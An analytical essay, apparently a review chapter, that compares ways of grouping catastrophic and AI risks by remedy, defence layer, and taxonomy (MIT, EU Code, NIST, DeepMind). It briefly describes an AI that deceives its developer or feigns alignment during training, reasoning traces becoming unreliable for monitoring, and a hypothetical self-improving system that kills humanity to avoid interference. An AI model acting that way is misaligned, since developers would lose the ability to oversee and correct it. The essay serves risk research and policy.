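DeepMind's structural risks are close to a leftover group, because they have no obvious remedy in common. Shah and colleagues include people gradually losing control of political and economic decisions, AI companions that distract people from real relationships, and the possibility that AI systems become conscious and deserve moral consideration. Shah and colleagues do expect better alignment techniques to help put solutions into practice once people have agreed on them.

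If funders allocate money by group, risks without a known remedy may get none, even though they need research most. An analyst can reduce this problem by keeping these risks in the table with research listed as their remedy, along with a rough estimate of how likely that research is to find something that works.

Remedies also change faster than the harms they address. Suppose attackers begin to make DNA on their own machines, and screening orders placed with DNA companies now reduces A and B by only 0.1 each. The similarity of A and B falls from 0.74 to 0.27, while that of A and D rises from 0.45 to 0.65. Both pathogens are as deadly as before and spread in the same way, but they no longer belong in the same group. In its report on AI and biology, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) says that gaps in biological data and in tests of AI models make it hard to design remedies that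 will still work as the models improve. The experts it consulted nevertheless agreed on using several layers of defence now, including safeguards on models and screening of orders.

An organisation built around such groups would have to reorganise whenever a remedy failed or a better one appeared. It could instead revise the table every year but reorganise its departments only after a change in the groups had lasted for some time.

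A remedy that works against many risks causes the opposite problem, because it makes all the profiles look alike. More than 60% of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey thought that incident reporting, independent audits and risk assessments would each work against all four risks. Such a measure may be an excellent use of money, but it can't help decide which risks belong together. In the invented matrix, monitoring reduces A, C and D, which fall into two groups. If the team responsible for {C, D} ran the monitoring alone, it might look for deception and hacking and pay too little attention to people asking about pathogens. General remedies need their own team to serve every group.

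The list of four remedies leaves out any that apply after an attack begins to succeed. Adding vaccines would make A and B more similar, and adding backup power would do the same for C and D. Remedies can also be sorted by whether they prevent a catastrophe, respond to it or build the ability to withstand it.

### When one safeguard protects against several risks

Remedy profiles, unlike groupings by technology or causal mechanism, show which risks will get worse together if a safeguard weakens. If the remedies in the invented matrix act independently, the share of a risk that remains is the product of the shares that each remedy leaves. For A, that is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.34. If monitoring stopped working, 0.42 of the risk would remain, an increase of 25%. D would also rise by 25% and C by 43%, while B wouldn't change. A government that learned of the failure would then know to reassess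 A, C and D.

This matters now because the reasoning that models write out before they answer is becoming a less reliable basis for monitoring them.

Some events disable several remedies at once. If someone steals a model's weights or the developer releases them, remedies 1 and 3 both fail, and only DNA screening still protects against A. This leaves 0.6 of the risk, so A is no longer better defended than B.

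Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a set of safeguards can be much weaker than it appears if the safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose that ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and that a disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one technique.

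To see how far real techniques resemble either case, Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three techniques that take relatively few resources to use could all fail under the same five conditions. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail if, for example, the model learns early in its training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing one. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalizes wrongly from it and acts dangerously in new situations.

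Dung and Mai base the comparison on argument rather than experiments, and call it exploratory. It covers only techniques for training or designing a system, so it doesn't show whether monitoring or DNA screening would fail under the same conditions. DNA screening probably wouldn't fail, since a laboratory supplier can check an order without relying on any AI model to behave well.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual circumstances to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They suggest combining debate between AI systems with direct changes to a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Nobody yet knows whether debate works well in practice. An analyst can apply the same reasoning to a remedy matrix by listing under each column the conditions that would make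 that remedy fail. Two risks with no remedy in common, and so a similarity of 0, may still have remedies that fail under the same condition.

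## Sorting catastrophes by where they can be stopped

Researchers who study global catastrophes, meaning disasters that could kill a large share of humanity, have mostly specialised by source, such as asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics or nuclear war. Two papers instead group these risks by later points in the chain from hazard to harm, where people might still interrupt it. One of their groups already has a remedy under development, which offers a rare chance to see what happens after a regrouping.

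### Three dimensions of a catastrophe

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each catastrophe along three dimensions: the critical system that fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and the human failure to prevent or limit the damage.

A critical system is anything whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from the physical conditions for life, through cells and organs, to ecosystems, food supply and health care. A failure can spread through nature, as dust does in the atmosphere, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or by copying itself, as viruses and computer worms do. These routes can combine, as when infected people board planes and speed up a pandemic. On the human side, individuals misjudge risks, institutions lack staff or have bad incentives,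 and countries fail to enforce agreements. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios on a grid of critical systems and ways of spreading: an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and the shock of abruptly stopping artificial cooling of the planet. They placed six strategies on a second grid of the same design: deflecting asteroids, making digital systems resilient, producing food without photosynthesis, limiting human contact in a pandemic, nuclear disarmament, and restricting the spread of risky technologies. Overlaying the grids shows which strategies address several scenarios and which dangers no strategy covers.

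Avin and colleagues leave the human failures out of both grids because including them would split each scenario into many finer ones. A pandemic that spreads because a government did not monitor animal diseases needs a different policy from one that starts with a laboratory leak, although both affect the same systems and spread in the same ways.

On these grids, the example risks A and B are both bioengineered pathogens and occupy the same squares. D, the AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, is closest to weaponised AI. C fits none of the eight scenarios, though Avin and colleagues mention accidents with advanced AI as a more speculative danger.

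### Three disasters that block the sun

The paper's main example groups asteroid strikes, super-eruptions and nuclear war. An asteroid throws up dust, an eruption releases sulphur, and burning cities produce soot. If enough of this material reaches the upper atmosphere, it can block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail worldwide. A way to produce food without sunlight would help in all three cases.

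Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a "winter" over a century is 5% from nuclear war, 1% from an eruption and 0.01% from an asteroid. An asteroid specialist would see almost no use for emergency food, because asteroids would create the need about once every 10,000 centuries. The three causes together give a chance of about 6%, but a nuclear war specialist would already see most of the value of emergency food, because nuclear war accounts for 5 of those 6 percentage points. Grouping the causes by remedy therefore adds most when several are about equally likely, or when the people who could develop the remedy study one of the rarer causes.

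Avin and colleagues conclude only that food policies may deserve more attention than people first thought. They still see a case for disarmament and asteroid deflection. They also warn that a strategy shouldn't get priority just because it applies to many risks, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk matter too.

### What research on emergency food has found

*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on this remedy. A "resilient food" must feed a significant share of the world, stay in production during the catastrophe, and scale up before stored food runs out, which would happen in about six months. Some of these foods need no sunlight. Factories can grow edible bacteria on natural gas, and converted paper mills could turn plant fibre into sugar. The review puts the cost of a day's calories at $1.65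 to $2.81 for the bacteria and $0.43 to $0.91 for the sugar. Other options, such as seaweed, simple greenhouses and cold-tolerant crops moved towards the tropics, make better use of the remaining light.

*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports the first tests of some of those crops in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. In tropical conditions, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the global average, and potatoes and canola also did well. In temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers could still gather the grain by hand, but a harvesting machine would recover much less. Existing crop models don't include this failure, so they may overestimate how much cereal temperate countries could grow. The experiment was small, with six pots of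 tropical wheat and one pot each of tropical canola and potato.

Technology is only part of the problem. According to one model in García Martínez and colleagues' review, simple measures such as rationing, cutting waste, and feeding people the crops that now go to animals and biofuel would raise the available food in a severe nuclear winter from 15% to 51% of what the world needs. But if international food trade stopped completely, famine would affect 32% to 85% of the population even with several resilient foods in production.

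The three disasters also share the remedy less fully than the grid implies. A full-scale nuclear war might destroy electricity grids and factories as well as block sunlight, and a country without working industry can't make protein from natural gas. Its factories would probably survive an eruption on another continent. BRAF drugs worked in lung cancer but failed in colorectal cancer, and here too the surrounding system can stop a remedy that suits the shared mechanism. Nuclear war may not even belong in the group. García Martínez and colleagues note that this depends on how many weapons the countries use, how well the targets burn, and whether the smoke rises high enough.

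The best remedy also depends on how severe the catastrophe is. According to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, researchers at Penn State University estimate that corn production would fall by 7% after a regional nuclear war and by 80% after a large global one. García Martínez and colleagues would respond to a mild loss of sunlight mainly by protecting trade and redirecting animal feed, and would turn to many of the new foods only if the loss were severe.

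The same review also groups together events that disable electricity or industry worldwide, including solar storms, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so severe that essential workers die or stay at home. Without fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, yields of the four main staple crops would fall by an estimated 35% to 48%. A, B and D could therefore all lead to the same food shortage, although preventing them takes different measures, such as vaccines against a virus and secure software against hackers. Plans for farming without industry would help after any of them.

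### How much credit the regrouping deserves

Most of these results came after 2018, but the grouping is older. In *Feeding everyone*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) discussed super-eruptions, impacts and nuclear winter together, along with crop diseases and other threats to farming. They rated nine scenarios and proposed foods such as mushrooms and methane-fed bacteria. García Martínez and colleagues trace the start of the field to an earlier book by the same two engineers. Avin and colleagues cite that book when they suggest alternative foods, and the review cites their work as one of nine that support developing such foods.

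The funding also supports this. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave Penn State $109,063 to plan research on food after a nuclear winter. It followed this in 2020 with $3,064,660 over four years for research on food after a global catastrophe, naming nuclear war, asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes as examples. Open Philanthropy says its interest began with the work of Denkenberger and colleagues at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation he co-founded. The planning grant mentioned only war, so the case for this research may have been strong enough without the other two causes.

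Avin and colleagues deserve modest credit for the food research, because they gave an existing group of disasters a place in a general scheme. Their paper had more influence elsewhere. According to an introduction to its 2024 reprint, it provided a framework for much of the research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where they worked. Grouping by a shared remedy deserves more credit for the food research, because Denkenberger and Pearce started by asking how to feed everyone and then collected the disasters to which the answer applied.

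Sorting catastrophes this way has not reorganised the wider field. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,437 documents and found ten clusters of research that mostly follow the major risks. It has also not secured steady funding for emergency food. ALLFED halved its programmes and team in 2025 and says, in an appeal for donations, that much of its work doesn't fit funders' categories of AI, biology and climate. In the earlier *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) gives a more direct cause: the organisation's largest funder had moved its priorities towards AI safety.

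Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*, propose a still broader group that includes all massive, abrupt shocks to the food system, whether from war, volcanoes, pandemics, AI or something else. The remedies remain largely untried at scale. In September 2026, Jehn, in *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, was still urging governments to fund pilot projects and to agree on trade rules before a disaster.

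### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg wanted categories that would guide policy, so in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) they classified risks by the stages at which people could stop a disaster before it killed everyone, rather than by the system it damages. They identified three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. They assign every risk one class for each layer, according to how it might get through that layer.

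| Layer | How the risk gets through | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | By its origin | Natural; unseen, accident or malicious (few people involved); latent, commons or conflict (many people involved) |
| Response | By how it grows | Large, leverage or cascading |
| Resilience | By how it ends humanity | Ubiquity, vector or agency (kills everyone directly); habitat or capability (makes long-term survival impossible) |

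The classes by origin depend on how many people cause the harm and whether they foresee or intend it. When a few people cause it, the risk is unseen if they don't realise that their work is dangerous, an accident if they foresee the harm but don't intend it, and malicious if they intend it. The same distinctions apply to large populations. The widespread use of asbestos was a latent risk before doctors understood its dangers. People who know about the damage but fail to act together create a commons risk, and people who deliberately harm each other create a conflict risk.

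A large risk, such as an asteroid strike, has global effects before anyone can respond. A leverage risk grows enormously in very few steps, as when a handful of people in a chain of command launch a nuclear war. A cascading risk grows through many smaller steps, which usually leaves more time to respond.

In the last layer, ubiquity risks reach everywhere people could live, vector risks travel with people, and agency risks involve someone who deliberately tries to reach everybody. Habitat risks ruin the environment, and capability risks take away something a society needs to recover.

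Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an engineered pandemic released by terrorists as malicious, cascading and vector. These labels fit A and B equally well, because they don't depend on whether the terrorists had help from AI. D is also malicious, but it grows by leverage because it attacks a weak point in key infrastructure. An analyst can therefore group D with the pathogens when planning prevention and separate it from them when planning the response.

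### The AI example

One of the paper's examples resembles an extreme version of C. In it, a machine-learning system improves itself much faster than anyone expected, perhaps by collecting its own training data. It becomes a powerful agent with its own objectives and kills humanity to prevent interference with those objectives.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the origin as unseen, on the grounds that nobody in 2020 knew of a learning algorithm that could behave this way. They classify the growth as leverage if a single improvement to the algorithm sets it off, but allow that it could instead be a rapid cascade. They classify the ending as agency because the system acts on purpose.

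Each class suggests a different defence. Institutions can guard against unseen risks by adopting general rules for managing risky research and regularly looking for new dangers. Responders can counter leverage by identifying in advance the few steps at which a small change has huge effects, since blocking even one of them would help a great deal. Agency weakens the last layer of defence. An isolated island may escape a virus that nobody carries there, but a deliberate attacker can anticipate where survivors will hide. One proposal is to build self-sufficient underground refuges that are always occupied.

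The first label is out of date because California's SB 53 already covers models that evade their developer's control, so developers can no longer claim they didn't know about the danger. "Accident" now fits better, and it points to more specific remedies, such as fail-safe designs, insurance that makes developers pay for expected damage, or avoiding the technology. C moved to another class because people learned more, although the steps from the system to the harm stayed the same.

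### Multiplying the three probabilities

To cause extinction, a risk has to get through every layer. Let *c* be the probability that it causes a catastrophe. Let *g* be the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has happened, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The probability of extinction from this risk is their product:

p = c × g × e

With the invented values c = 0.1, g = 0.2 and e = 0.05, p is 0.001. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 suffer the catastrophe. It becomes global in 20 of those, and humanity dies out in one.

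Halving any of the three factors halves the product. If better prevention lowers *c* to 0.05, p falls to 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Lowering *g* to 0.1 or *e* to 0.025 has the same effect. Equal percentage-point reductions, however, change the risk by different amounts. Taking 0.05 off *c* halves the risk, taking it off *g* cuts the risk by a quarter, and taking it off *e* eliminates the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times the same money could halve each factor. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and hardly anything can lower it, so they would spend on deflection and food instead of response.

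The advice to spend on all three layers depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the first $10 million spent on any layer halves its factor, the second cuts the remainder by a quarter, and the third cuts what is left by a tenth. Spending all $30 million on prevention leaves 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 34% of the risk. Spending $10 million on each layer leaves 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If every $10 million halved a factor regardless of earlier spending, both plans would leave 12.5% and there would be no reason to spread the money. A small budget may also run out while one layer is still the best place to spend, so the advice applies mainly to large budgets.

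Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit two limits to their analysis. They don't explain how to divide money between different risks, though they suggest that others could write a formula for each risk and add assumptions about what spending achieves. They also leave out interactions between layers and between risks. For example, travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, so a stronger response would weaken resilience.

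The rule about halving can fail when the factors interact. For example, half the catastrophes behind *c* might be mild ones that never become global, and a new safety measure might prevent only those. Then *c* would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, but *g* would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 because only the severe catastrophes remain, so the probability of extinction would still be 0.001. This could easily happen with AI if developers fix the failures they see often and leave the rare, severe ones.

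Some conditions weaken every layer at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call them risk factors and give poor global governance as an example. If bad relations between countries raised each of the three probabilities by half, the risk of extinction would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, times as high. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether reducing risk factors does more good than working on particular risks.

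### Two nuclear wars

The two schemes differ most clearly on nuclear war. Avin and colleagues treat it as one scenario, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two and put them in different classes.

| Scenario | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
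| An asteroid strike causes years of darkness | Natural | Large | Habitat |

Avin and colleagues group nuclear war with an asteroid strike because both block sunlight. The scheme that sorts catastrophes by where they can be stopped puts a nuclear war started by a false alarm in the same class as an asteroid strike only in the last layer. For prevention, it groups that war with the accidental escape of a pathogen from a laboratory, since careful design and operating procedures can reduce the risk of both. A nuclear war that results from escalation is never in the same class as an asteroid strike, because diplomacy might prevent it and its survivors need the means to rebuild more than they need food that grows without sunlight.

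The grid is therefore more useful for deciding whether to develop emergency food, because it shows every disaster in which people would need such food. It is little help in preventing a war, because it leaves out the dimension that includes faulty warning systems and failed diplomacy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the two schemes as complementary. They note that natural and engineered pandemics might need different policies even if both damage the same systems and spread in the same way.

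Their own classes still don't separate A from B. To separate them, an analyst has to record which safeguards failed, as in Avin and colleagues' third dimension, because only the attacker in A had to get past an AI model's safeguards.

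## How existing AI risk taxonomies group risks

The two schemes for global catastrophes both start from where people might stop a disaster. Most AI risk taxonomies start instead from the harm, who intended it, or what an auditor can test.

### Four questions to ask of a taxonomy

The schemes are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each. What decides a risk's top-level category? Do the risks in a category lead to harm through the same steps? Do the same remedies reduce all the risks in a category? Can one risk fall in two categories?

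For the questions about steps and remedies, a scheme scores "yes" if the answer holds for nearly all the risks in most categories. It scores "partly" if the answer holds for only some categories, some remedies or one part of the chain from hazard to harm, and "no" if the answer usually doesn't hold. Readers can check a score by taking two very different risks that fit a category's definition and seeing what they have in common. The scores are judgments based on the published definitions, and someone who works with a scheme every day might change a few of them.

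The worked example is D, the AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, because it fits into every scheme. B, the pathogen made without AI, fits into none of them because they cover only risks from AI. Limiting a scheme to AI risks already groups risks by technology, before any categories are drawn.

### Separate lists for causes and harms

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest collection of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted the 1,725 risks in its 2026 version from 74 earlier frameworks (*The AI risk repository*, 2026). They wanted to reduce confusion over terms such as "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

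Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain in an earlier preprint that the Repository has two taxonomies because they couldn't combine the frameworks they had collected into one. Some frameworks sorted risks by broad causes and others by narrower hazards and harms. A broad category such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" had no counterpart among narrow ones such as "noisy training data", so the team built a separate taxonomy for each kind.

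The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's deployment. Each risk gets exactly one label for each factor, with "other" for unclear or mixed cases. Of the risks with enough detail to code, 42% were coded as caused by AI systems, 38% as caused by humans and 21% as "other". The last group includes harms that arise from the interaction between people and AI systems.

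D, A and the fake nude images that students made in Almendralejo all get the codes "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment". A terrorist with a virus and a teenager with a commercial app therefore have identical entries. The codes cover who starts the chain of events, whether they do so intentionally, and when, but they leave out the steps that follow, which a full account of a causal mechanism needs.

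Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the codes to choose remedies, with training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from AI actions. This might work for careless employees, but the party who causes a harm is often not the one best placed to prevent it. The approach fails for A and D, where the human is an attacker whom training will not reform and one of the main remedies is a technical safeguard on the model.

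The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains, grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Only some of these categories are effects, although Slattery and colleagues describe the taxonomy as a classification by effect. "Malicious actors and misuse" describes a cause. The socioeconomic domain includes "competitive dynamics", which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines as a risk because racing developers are more likely to release unsafe systems. That is also a cause, and it could lead to harm in any of the other domains.

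A and D share both a domain and a subdomain here. The subdomain covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. In the invented remedy matrix, however, A was much more similar to B than to D. Anyone using this subdomain to plan defences would first have to split it, because screening DNA orders does not protect a power grid.

D also fits a second subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", whose definition includes cyber-offence and allows for malicious human users. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that domains can overlap. They have not tested whether people outside their team would sort new risks the same way.

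*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence on that point. Rao and colleagues had a language model classify the risks in an earlier version of the Repository, using the definitions of the seven domains. Its choice matched the MIT team's in 83% of cases. Random guesses in the same proportions would match about 17% of the time, so the agreement is roughly 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the mismatches weren't clear errors. One was the risk that somebody uses an ideal system for a purpose its creators didn't intend. The MIT team had put it under the failures of AI systems, and the language model put it under misuse. Both answers are reasonable, but they lead to different remedies.

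Rao and colleagues also show that classifying risks by domain helps in comparing different sources. They compared 2,863 risks that developers had described in the documentation of their models with the risks in the Repository and with 869 real incidents. Malicious use and misinformation accounted for the largest share of incidents, but developers and researchers gave them relatively little attention. The comparison required one set of headings for all three sources, but for this purpose it doesn't matter much whether the risks under a heading share a remedy.

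The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice separates causes from harms in another way. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that signatories must always assess four "specified" systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

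They must also look for other risks, and the Code's appendix gives types of risk to consider. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists these as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the appendix separately lists sources of risk, including what a model can do. CSET adds what a model tends to do, such as making things up, and features of how people can use it.

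D appears on all three lists. Its source is the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, the specified risk is cyber offence, and the type of harm is a threat to public security. This overlap is a strength because the lists describe three points on one causal chain. A developer who fills in all three has begun to describe a causal mechanism and can ask at each point what would interrupt it.

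The four specified risks don't follow one principle, however. Chemical and biological threats are kinds of weapon, cyber offence is a kind of act, and loss of control is an event. A misaligned system that broke into other computers to escape its developer would count as both loss of control and cyber offence. Grouping chemical and biological threats together also combines weapons that need different defences outside the AI model. Refusals and access limits can hinder someone seeking either a nerve agent or a virus, but DNA screening and vaccines only help against the virus.

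That emphasis on the model suits the Code's audience, because the safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built on them. Even so, signatories agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, the software others build around a model and the computing power available when it runs, which can affect how dangerous the model is.

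### Malice, malfunction and wide deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, malicious use is the intentional use of AI to cause harm. Malfunctions occur when an AI system fails or operates outside its intended limits, and systemic risks are wider harms to society.

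Malicious use includes scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. A and D both belong to this category. Their perpetrators have a motive to get around safeguards, so a developer can use many of the same measures against a blackmailer and a terrorist, including monitoring and checks on users. The other remedies differ, as they did in the MIT subdomain.

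The middle category, malfunctions, is harder to defend as a guide to remedies. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* includes both reliability problems and possible loss of control in it. This would group the false alarm at the Baltimore-area school with C, the system that deceives its developer. Better image recognition, or a second person to check the alarm, would help at the school but wouldn't do much about C, and making a deceptive system more capable could make it more dangerous.

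Google DeepMind's four areas differ from this scheme mainly in separating mistakes from misalignment, which makes them a better guide to remedies. A single category for both may still suit a report for governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not recommend specific policies, and an official who wants to know what can go wrong with AI may find three headings easier to remember than 24.

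The classification of C also depends on whose intentions count. In the MIT causal taxonomy, an outcome is intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal, and the goal can belong to an AI system, so C is an intentional harm by an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies C as a malfunction because the developer intended something else. Merging the two datasets by matching "intentional" with "malicious" would therefore misclassify C.

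### What an auditor can test

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, the auditors who criticise other taxonomies for mixing mechanisms, harms and root causes, based their own taxonomy on work on more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors. It has ten categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. At the lowest level, they split or merge risks according to how an auditor would test for them. Within the bias and fairness category, for example, an auditor needs statistics to find unequal outcomes, a close reading of content to find demeaning portrayals, and repeated checks over months or years to find feedback loops. Environmental impact has no sub-groups because one method covers all of it.

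One taxonomy separates each risk from the mechanisms by which it appears, and attaches tests to the mechanisms. A leak of sensitive information, for instance, is one risk with four mechanisms, two of which have tests so far. A worked example uses published test results for an early version of the language model GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses from its input in none of the trials when it had seen no example of such a leak, in 51% after one example, and in 84% after three. An auditor who reported only an average would hide that the safeguard held when the model had seen no examples but often failed after just one.

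Risks that share a test may need different remedies, but tests and remedies are related because a company usually repeats the test after a fix to see whether it worked. Risks that need different tests therefore often go to different teams. Similarly, Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate attacks from ordinary failures because anticipating an adversary and checking quality are different disciplines.

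Their top-level categories, though, are as mixed as those they criticise. Environmental impact is a harm. Governance, which covers missing procedures and unclear responsibilities, is a cause by their own distinction, and agentic AI is a technology. Security and misuse combines attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting their training data, with attacks that use AI, such as D. Protecting the training data of a hospital's model would not help a power company. If an AI agent carried out most of the attack in D by itself, D could also belong under agentic AI.

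The same paper describes the generative AI profile that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024. The profile lists twelve risk areas, including confabulation (a model stating falsehoods as fact), data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias, information security and intellectual property. Galdon Clavell and colleagues used this list to look for gaps in their own taxonomy. They found that it covered seven of the areas directly and four partly. It left out intellectual property because testing a system can't settle questions of copyright or patents, and they prefer to tell users about that gap rather than claim a weak match.

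NIST's areas again come from different points on the causal chain. Confabulation is a kind of system failure, while environmental impact is a kind of damage. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person could fall under confabulation, privacy or bias, depending on the details. This overlap isn't a problem in a checklist, because a company that considers the case under three headings is unlikely to miss it.

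### The results side by side

| Scheme | What decides the top-level category | Shared mechanism? | Shared remedies? | Two places? | Where D goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who acts, whether on purpose, and when | Partly: only the start of the chain | No | No | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Mostly the harm, sometimes the cause | Partly: in some subdomains | Partly | Yes | Malicious actors and misuse; perhaps also AI system safety |
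| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malice, malfunction or effects on society | Partly: only the start of the chain | Partly: malfunctions need very different ones | Yes | Malicious use |
| EU Code, specified risks | Four dangers chosen by the drafters | Partly | Partly: mostly those applied to the model | Yes | Cyber offence |
| NIST profile | What can go wrong | Partly: in areas such as confabulation | Partly | Yes | Information security |
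| Eticas taxonomy | What can go wrong, with finer divisions by test method | Partly: recorded below the level of the risk | Partly: shared tests at the lowest level | Yes | Security and misuse; perhaps also agentic AI |
| Google DeepMind's four areas | Who, if anyone, has bad intent | Partly: only the start of the chain | Yes, except for structural risks | Yes | Misuse |

No scheme clearly groups risks by shared mechanism. Narrow categories such as confabulation come closest, but a taxonomy made only of these would be very long. Only Google DeepMind's scheme groups risks that have similar remedies, and it is the only one whose top-level groups were designed to do so.

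Of the seven taxonomies, only the MIT causal taxonomy prevents a risk from falling into two categories, partly by putting cases that are hard to classify under "other". It is also the least useful for choosing a remedy.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 AI risk frameworks and found four ways of grouping risks, by what can go wrong, by stage in the system's life, by origin and by ethical principle. IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups risks by stage, and a Chinese government framework groups them by origin. Remedy is not among the four, probably because a person can identify the harm from a description of the risk, but has to know how well the available measures work to group it by remedy.

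### Sorting the remedies themselves

Saeri and colleagues catalogued remedies rather than risks. They collected 831 remedies from 13 documents and tried grouping them by the risk each one addresses, but then chose another structure because it fitted more of them. With that structure they classified 815 remedies (98%). This seems at first to count against grouping risks by remedy.

Their final taxonomy has four categories:

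| Category | Remedies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Safety committees, protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Guarding the weights, training models to follow human intentions |
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing, access rules, monitoring after release |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Incident reports, access for outside researchers |

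The researchers adjusted the categories to fit the remedies, which makes the 98% less impressive. They began with four documents, compared five possible structures and chose a combination. They then looked for remedies that didn't fit, changed the taxonomy to include them, and tried it on another document, repeating this three times. Some categories are also very broad. "Risk management" and "testing and auditing" together hold 252 remedies, almost a third of the total, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both overlap with other categories. The 16 remedies that didn't fit include "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", which are hard to turn into specific tasks.

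The comparison with clustering by risk is weaker still. It took place during the first round, and the researchers don't report how many remedies each rejected structure would have held. They say the rejected structures could also be useful. They wanted the taxonomy to be comprehensive, easy to understand, and practical, meaning that the remedies in a group should be carried out by similar people, at a similar stage or by a similar process. This suits a manager who has to assign work, but someone choosing a defence against a particular danger needs a different grouping.

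Sorting remedies by risk is a different problem from sorting risks by remedy, and the first can fail where the second succeeds. In the invented matrix, each remedy works against at least two risks, so no remedy can be assigned to a single risk. The risks can still be sorted by remedy into {A, B} and {C, D}. The trouble Saeri and colleagues had with clustering by risk may show only that many remedies work against more than one risk.

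Missing information could also explain it, since many of the measures don't name a risk, although the documents contain more links than this suggests. Seven documents explicitly connect remedies to risks, and they supplied 539 of the 831 remedies (65%). Another 221 came from documents that connect them implicitly, and 71 from documents that don't connect them. NIST's profile alone supplied 203. A researcher could use the stated links to start a remedy matrix, although each document has its own list of risks and a stated link is not evidence that the remedy works.

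Such a matrix would leave out any remedy that the documents leave out. Most of the documents address organisations that develop or deploy the most capable models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* gives examples for all 23 subcategories, but they include neither DNA screening nor vaccines. In the invented matrix, DNA screening is the strongest remedy against A and the only one against B. Without these remedies on the list, no calculation could show that A belongs with B.

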